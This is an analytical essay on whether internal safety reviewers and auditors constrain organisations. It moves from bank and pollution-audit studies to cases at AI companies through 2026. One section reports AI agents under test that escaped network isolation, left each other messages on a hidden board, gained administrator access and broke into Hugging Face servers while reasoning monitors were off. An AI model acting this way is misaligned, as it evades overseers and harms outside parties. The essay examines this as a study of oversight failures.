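The reviewers approved about 80 percent of the applications they saw. If 5 percent of these loans would have defaulted without a review, and 2.5 percent of the approved ones did, then 15 percent of the rejected loans would have had to default for rejections alone to explain the improvement. The risk managers would have had to be very good at identifying bad loans from a file. Some of the improvement may instead have come from loan officers who dropped weak applications because they expected questions. The share of applications that ended in a loan was a third lower among those needing review, a bigger gap than rejections alone would produce, although these applicants also differed in other ways. If the prospect of review deterred some weak applications,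 the number of vetoes a safety function issues is a poor measure of its value.

Berg also tested whether checking loan officers backfires, since those who feel policed might put less effort into their own judgement. If it did, the review still did much more good than harm.

In *Session on “Risk Management”*, a conference discussion of the paper, DeYoung (2014) called the results large and very robust but wanted to know more about what explained them. The study compares having a second reviewer with having none, so it can't show whether it matters whom that reviewer answers to, a gap that is particularly important for safety functions. The average loan under review was only €139,000, so no single veto cost the bank much. The bank also had an informal understanding with its risk managers that they would accept a certain share of applications. The published version, *Playing the Devil's Advocate*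 (Berg, 2015), keeps the main estimate that default rates fell by more than half.

### Auditors chosen by lot in Gujarat

There is a proper experiment on reviewers from outside the firm, run in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The safeguards on paper were that auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

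Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all said the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which is less than it should have cost to take and analyse the samples at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

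The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of 473 factories around two cities to follow new rules for two years.

| | Ordinary audit | Experimental audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The factory | The researchers, by lot |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees | Fixed, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | A fifth of readings, unannounced |
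| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Late in the second year, they also visited some of the factories still under the old rules, without telling the auditors. This let the researchers compare the pollution levels auditors reported with the probable true levels.

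Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they looked believable and attracted no attention. Under the new rules, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average and by the most at the dirtiest factories. These factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far over the limit.

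Because the factories under the new rules were chosen at random, careful owners should have been about equally common in both groups. The experiment also separates the effect of the rules from the auditors' characters, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more honestly where the factory didn't hire them. This fits the mock lawsuits described earlier, in which people leaned towards whichever side they happened to be on.

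The results seem to conflict with those experiments in another respect. When Moore and colleagues changed how agents were paid, the agents' private valuations of a company hardly changed, but changing how auditors in Gujarat were hired, paid and checked made a great difference. This is probably because the agents sincerely believed their valuations, whereas an auditor who writes down a figure without taking a sample knows that it is invented. Pay and re-checks can stop people from reporting what they know to be false, but there is less reason to think they correct an honest bias.

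The main weakness is that the experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts need one another:

- Higher pay without re-checks would leave the auditor free to keep the money and take a bribe as well.
- Re-checks would do less if factories still chose their auditors, because a name for leniency would still bring in business.
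- Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of doing the work.

There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reports further in the second year, but it doesn't come from random assignment. About 30 percent of factories in both groups sent in no audit, and two years is too short to learn whether auditors and factories would have found new ways to collude. Still, auditors' fees were only about $420 a year higher per factory than under the old rules, not counting the cost of the re-checks.

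The experiment bears on all of Tirole's worries about collusion between a supervisor and the people supervised. Assigning auditors by lot broke up their relationships with factories, paying them centrally removed the easiest way for a factory to reward them, and re-checks let the regulator check what the auditor had seen. It also helped that the regulator acted on what it learned, since truthful reports might not have reduced pollution if nobody had punished it. The researchers matched 8,627 inspections of these factories with 4,269 warnings, orders and other actions.

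### Reviewers with one eye on the next job

Some firms use internal audit as training, where promising employees spend a year or two before moving into management. This gives auditors practical knowledge of the business and managers some understanding of controls. It also means that auditors may be reviewing managers who will later decide whether to hire them.

Christ and colleagues (2015) found that companies that rotate staff through internal audit and into management tended to have less reliable financial reports than companies that don't. This may be because auditors avoid annoying their future bosses. But inexperience could also explain it, since people who stay for two years know less about auditing than people who make a career of it. Firms also choose whether to rotate staff, and those that see audit mainly as a training ground may take all of their controls less seriously.

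The finding gives some support for barring reviewers from joining a product team soon after reviewing it, but it doesn't show that such a bar would work.

### Working around the organisation chart

There is much less measured evidence from hazardous industry, where serious accidents are too rare for most comparisons. In *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*, Balu instead interviewed 30 professionals at nine Australian resource companies to test Hopkins's claim that specialists lose their influence when they report through local business managers.

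According to the interviews, company structure affected how much influence specialists had, but so did support from senior leaders, management systems and the specialists' personal credibility. Specialists often got results by working around their formal roles.

Reporting lines still matter even if capable people can find a way past them, because a workaround depends on knowing whom to call and on being someone whose call an executive will take. A respected engineer with 20 years at the company can do that, but a new analyst in the same post probably can't, and the analyst may be the one who finds the fault. When the engineer retires, the company loses a channel that never appeared on its organization chart, and may not notice.

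Interviews are good at uncovering arrangements like these, which no index built from annual reports would detect, but they are weaker evidence about safety itself. The professionals described how much influence they thought they had, and interviews with 30 people at nine companies can't show whether those with more influence worked at sites with fewer accidents. People who feel ignored may also overestimate how much good their advice would have done.

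### From banks and factories to AI companies

Berg's bank and the Gujarat factories involve different conflicts of interest, and for AI companies that difference matters more than the difference in industry. At the bank, loan officers wanted to lend more than was good for their employer. The bank kept its mortgages instead of selling them, so it paid for the defaults itself and wanted its risk managers to catch bad loans. In Gujarat, the factory's owner gained from a false report, while the neighbours breathed the smoke. Auditors there reported more honestly when the factory could neither choose nor pay them and a regulator backed them with real penalties.

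An AI company faces both kinds of conflict. It is in the bank's position when a product team wants to ship a model that will embarrass the company and drive away customers. A reviewer with a steady salary and the power to block the release should help then, even from another building. The company is closer to the factory when the harm would fall mostly on strangers, as when a customer uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. Its leaders may then be content with a reviewer who reports that everything is just within the limit, and the bank results give little reason to expect an internal veto to survive.

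The decisions also differ in size. A risk manager who turned down a home loan cost the bank a little interest. Holding back a major AI model might cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and the whole company would know who had done it. None of these studies covers a reviewer in that position. The closest case is the boom before 2007, when cautious banks gave up profits that their rivals were making. Ellul and Yerramilli's result is most encouraging for that period, but that is also when the risk officer's influence is hardest to separate from the chief executive's own caution.

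Re-checks should transfer fairly well to AI safety tests, since many of them are repeatable. An outside team could rerun a random sample, as the engineering colleges did with smoke and waste water measurements. Suppose a company runs 50 tests before a release and misreports five of them. A team that repeats ten, chosen at random, has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. If the company misreports only one, the chance is 20 percent. The method can't check a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, because that judgement isn't a measurement that can be repeated. It would also miss any hazard the company has no test for, which was the problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

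We will probably never be able to tell from ordinary statistics which structure works best at AI companies. Suppose ten companies each have a 10 percent chance of a serious incident every year, and five of them adopt a well-designed safety function that halves that chance. After ten years, there would still be a 22 percent chance that those five had suffered at least as many incidents as the other five. A real comparison would be even harder, because there are fewer than ten leading AI companies, they copy one another's arrangements, and the technology will change many times in ten years.

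A company could learn more by running its own experiment. Large AI companies make many small updates a year, and a company could randomly assign half of its updates to reviewers who report to the board and the rest to reviewers who report to the product team. A separate group, unaware of which reviewers had handled each update, could then count the problems that got through. This would cost little and would hold the leaders' attitude constant, as Berg's study did. But a company is unlikely to assign reviewers to its flagship model at random, so the results would come mostly from releases that it could easily delay.

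## What has happened to safety functions at AI companies

AI companies' record since 2022 is the nearest thing to a direct test of their safety functions. The evidence is court testimony, official post-mortems, leaked documents and complaints from people who left. Most of it concerns OpenAI, partly because the company's directors and former staff testified under oath in 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk.

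### A safety board that Microsoft bypassed

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful models before release. That year Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2024), Microsoft denied this at first and changed its story only after a former OpenAI employee spoke up and reporters asked questions.

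Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI until 2024, testified about the episode. She didn't think the model was very dangerous but wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The product team went ahead without the reviewers, who therefore had no chance to notice a hazard. A veto has little effect if the people who run the servers can release a model without asking for approval.

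The trial also revived a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch. Neither is neutral, since the lawyer was arguing a case and McCauley had voted to fire Altman.

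That vote, also in November 2023, is the most drastic use of an internal check at any AI company. The board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Senator Warren's office cites a Reuters report that the directors were also worried about selling new technology before understanding its consequences. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. Even Campbell testified that Altman's return had seemed the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they couldn't use it without risking the company.

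### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team never received it, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

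OpenAI's defenders can say that the safety work moved to other teams. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified that other teams were doing some of the research, and Field (2026) reported from the trial that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. The Superalignment team also did research rather than reviewing releases, so closing it didn't take away anyone's power to block one.

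The episode shows how weak a promised budget can be. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's computing power grew. If a company triples its computing power every year, a fifth of today's total will be about 2 percent of the total in two years. The team could also do little about a broken promise except complain or resign.

OpenAI's preparedness team, which tested new models for dangerous abilities, also lost its leader twice within a year. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare applications. OpenAI described the 2025 change as a reorganisation that put all safety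 governance under its Safety Advisory Group.

Both heads later worked on making OpenAI's models more useful. Nobody has shown that this affected how they judged risks, but this kind of career path makes capture more likely. In the same period, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions weren't "very fair" and that the company's practices remained rigorous.

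### Two delays that came out in court

Weeks after the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee. Altman, the chief executive, would help lead it (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*), and OpenAI (2024) listed him alongside three other directors. He was therefore overseeing the safety of releases that he also had commercial reasons to want.

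That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body of the board, chaired by Kolter (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman left the committee. After the company's restructuring in October 2025, Kolter sat only on the board of the nonprofit that oversees the business, and Fortune (2025) reported that the committee had four members.

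The committee appears to have used its power to delay releases. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". The committee also held up other models by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence of an internal check working at an AI company, because a witness gave it under oath and could have been questioned about it. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost. The absence of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays were short and cost the company little, which wouldn't test whether the check is reliable. Kolter also has an interest in the committee looking effective.

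Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time, and the campaigners found no public sign that it has its own staff. The two directors OpenAI added to its boards in July 2026 both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A committee like this depends on management to report problems, and nobody outside the company knows whether it heard about the events of that May and June.

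### Seven weeks of warnings

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented failure at any AI company. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security holes. It ran them as agents, able to act on computers by themselves, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They left each other notes there, which grew into a message board.

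OpenAI's staff saw parts of this well before the break-in. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't learn what the message board meant |
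| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary |
| 4–5 July | The service crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | Staff took the service offline and blocked the known routes, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

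By 19 July, agents had already run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

OpenAI has automated monitors that read an agent's recorded reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

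OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly about the missed warnings. The technical report states that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several signs. Not For Private Gain thinks the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

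By 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, the responders had established that agents were communicating through a channel that wasn't meant for it and using it to move through the network. They didn't need hindsight to see this. OpenAI is partly right to plead hindsight, because nobody knew in June that the agents would attack another company, and a big AI company must see many odd alerts that turn out to be harmless.

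The failure also came when stopping would have caused relatively little disruption. Pausing the tests for a few days wouldn't have moved a public launch date, and one of the models being tested was an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release. Production pressure may have played some part, since results from such tests help decide when products can ship, but the published accounts don't mention any. The simpler explanation is that nobody with the authority to stop the tests had the whole picture.

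OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As with the Navy's submarine certificates, the default is to stop when in doubt. This rule would have helped on 27 June only if the alert had counted as one of the most severe.

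### The August pause

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and safety work and delayed the release of Astra, its next flagship model. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, at what the company called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Not For Private Gain reports that the run had restarted by the end of the month, and Astra models are now publicly available.

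OpenAI gave the break-in and Astra's own abilities as separate reasons for its stricter safeguards. It had concluded that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the higher of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. If that finding alone would have caused the delay, the internal check worked on an expensive release.

It's hard to tell whether it would have. The company reached the finding within weeks of a public embarrassment, when it had good reason to look careful. Its framework also had no safeguards ready for a model at the critical level, so the company was working them out during the pause. The framework probably influenced how OpenAI handled Astra, because it gave staff a published limit to point to. But the break-in probably explains why the pause was so broad and why it began when it did, since an outside victim had already gone to the police.

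A pause of several weeks still sets a company back when its competitors are this close. The August events show that OpenAI's leaders can stop important work, but they don't show that the leaders would do so on their reviewers' judgment alone.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, one of the outside organisations that examined it. Wang was a programme manager.

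The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the allegation in that report was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

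On 9 October OpenAI added that it had dismissed the researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. It hasn't said publicly what the violations were.

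The three researchers deny wrongdoing. In a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, published on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, a news site. It had reported on 1 September that a technique used in Astra might make the model harder to monitor. They also denied any improper dealings with METR. Each has given a separate account:

- Korbak says that OpenAI gave its reason only verbally, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote.
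- Wang was told that the problem was access to an executive's email. Wang says that the company had granted the access for recruiting, and that the IT department never acted on a request to remove it.
- Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models possible to monitor. The letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three because they put safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

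Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without exposing secrets or inviting a lawsuit. An AI company does need strict rules about confidential material. The researchers know what OpenAI told them, but they may not know everything it found. Their three accounts differ, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of several violations, but also with a company looking for reasons to remove people it already distrusted.

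The dismissals could make other staff more cautious regardless of who is right. The letter warned that they were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". If OpenAI had said that the three sent a particular file to the wrong person, their colleagues would know not to send such files. Because it gave only a general reason, a cautious employee may decide to tell outside assessors as little as possible. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety delivered the news. If so, a reporting line separate from the product teams wouldn't have protected these researchers, because the head of their own function no longer trusted them.

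The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting outside auditors' access. OpenAI hasn't ended that work so far, and METR was among the embedded assessors it announced in November. That counts in OpenAI's favour, although many people were watching when it made the announcement.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if it couldn't meet the safety requirements for a model's abilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls this the most important case of a company weakening its own rules. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks such changes.

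Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down while rivals kept building, which would have been commercially devastating. Karnofsky said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

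By Karnofsky's reasoning, a stronger veto can make reviewers less likely to find hazards. In the imaginary check from the start, an automatic stop would raise the last factor from 0.6 to 1. But if it also made testers reluctant to conclude that a model was dangerous, and the chance of noticing a hazard fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the check would catch 28 percent of hazards instead of 34 percent.

Anthropic's record under the old policy gives some reason to doubt that the effect was that strong. In May 2025 the company applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 although it hadn't established that the model needed them. But extra protections cost much less than a pause, so that decision didn't test the most expensive part of the policy.

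The less charitable reading is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Both readings can be true. Anthropic changed the rule openly and gave its reasons, which is better than keeping a rule and ignoring it. But reviewers can no longer point to a commitment to pause, and Anthropic removed it without anyone having shown that the danger had gone away.

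Legal enforcement may have encouraged companies to promise less. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it, which left the detailed commitments in its main policy unenforceable under the law. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI did the same with its Frontier Governance Framework. The critics who make this argument want stricter regulation, but a company's lawyers would have an obvious reason to prefer fewer binding commitments.

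### Rules that gave way at release

In three other cases a company had a published rule and released a model that arguably broke it.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model with "high" cybersecurity ability. Critics argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to measure that ability. OpenAI had identified the hazard, but it also decided what its own rule meant, which had the same effect as a waiver without anyone having to approve one.

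xAI, Musk's AI company, had a simpler rule. In August 2025 it undertook not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing software. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. In Gujarat, readings just below the legal limit were a sign of false reporting, but a single score proves nothing.

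Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update makes a model much more capable. On 12 February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked about safety evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then that extra tests had shown the new version to be safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If so, Google published the documentation late, but that doesn't show that its reviewers missed anything or that anyone overruled them. There is no comparable public evidence about what happens inside Google DeepMind's reviews.

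### Departures at xAI

xAI came under much heavier criticism in January 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. CNN reported that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator in the weeks before. Three people who worked on safety there had announced their departures around the same time, without publicly giving reasons. In February a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company. Musk's answer was that safety at xAI was everyone's job.

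The departures don't show that anyone warned about the images or that Musk ignored a warning, and anonymous former employees may have grievances. There is clearer evidence that outside pressure made xAI act, since it tightened the restrictions only after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation. Building safety into product teams also rests on the principle that safety is everyone's job, but it needs people on those teams who know how to find hazards and leaders who want to hear about them.

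### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, Meta staff assessed new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public debate. In May 2025, NPR, citing internal documents, reported that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta made this change without a public dispute over a particular release.

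Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. NPR's documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated reviews meant it needed fewer people.

Automation could free reviewers to spend more time on difficult cases, and its decisions aren't affected by hopes of promotion. But it relies on a questionnaire that the product team fills in, so the team could adjust its answers until they pass, as some loan officers did with a computer score. The questionnaire also won't reveal a hazard the team hasn't thought of. Without figures for what the old reviewers caught, outsiders can't tell whether the new system is worse.

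### Releases that companies held back

Some companies have held back models without any public scandal. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November and became very popular, so Anthropic may have given up a great deal by holding Claude back. But the founders made that decision when the company was young and had no product to protect, so no reviewer had to overrule anyone.

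In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, which anyone would be able to download and run. He said the company needed time for more safety tests because it couldn't take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it about three weeks later. Nobody has said who asked for the tests. OpenAI was going to give the model away, so the delay cost it less than delaying a paid product would have.

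In both cases leaders seem to have acted before any outside shock. That is encouraging, but these leaders wanted to be careful, so the cases don't show whether a safety function can restrain leaders who don't want to be.

### Why the record looks worse than the truth, and better

The press usually doesn't hear about a safety team's objection to a release unless it leads to a dispute. If reviewers ask for two more weeks and the executive agrees, nobody has a reason to call a journalist, and the company may not want customers to know that its model had a problem. If the executive refuses, a reviewer may resign and say why. OpenAI's board committee formally asked for two delays, and the public learned of them because Musk happened to sue.

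Suppose that reviewers at AI companies give 100 serious warnings, and that leaders act on 70 of them. If outsiders hear about 5 percent of the warnings that leaders accept and half of those they reject, the public record will contain 3 or 4 accepted warnings and 15 rejected ones. A reader would conclude that leaders act on about a fifth of warnings, when they actually act on 70 percent.

Other biases make the companies look better than they are. Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose shares they had earned if they ever criticised the company, so some presumably kept quiet. A company can announce a pause and leave out the warnings it ignored beforehand. Warnings that a manager softened and hazards that nobody noticed don't appear in the record unless visible harm follows.

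The record is also more detailed for some companies than for others. OpenAI looks bad partly because it published a detailed account of its worst incident and because so many of its people have testified. We know much less about Google DeepMind's reviews, which may be because they work well or because nobody has sued.

### The step that fails most often

The cases can still be sorted by how far the safety check got. The table includes only the cases with enough detail to judge, plus the flattering version of GPT-4o described earlier.

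| Case | Noticed | Reported to someone who could act | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | No, reviewers were bypassed | No | No |
| Flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | Partly | Partly | No |
| Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Yes | Probably | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents' message board, May 2026 | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Alert of 27 June 2026 | Yes | Yes, to on-call staff | No |
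| Two models delayed by OpenAI's board committee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the break-in |

In these six failures, the last step, stopping, failed most often. In three of them, the company had clearly identified the problem and went ahead anyway, and in a fourth, GPT-4o, testers had at least sensed it. But a case normally becomes public only if somebody noticed a problem and told somebody else, so a list like this will nearly always make the last step look weakest. The break-in is the only case in which investigators reconstructed what staff had known over several weeks, and in that case both reporting and stopping failed. Similar investigations elsewhere might well find more warnings that never reached anyone with the power to act.

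The table shows that each kind of failure happens and that an internal body can delay a model. It can't show how often checks fail, because nobody knows how many unreported successes and unnoticed hazards are missing from it. The record contains no clear case of reviewers inside an AI company blocking a flagship release that its chief executive was determined to ship. Such cases may have happened without becoming public, since neither side would have had much reason to talk about them.
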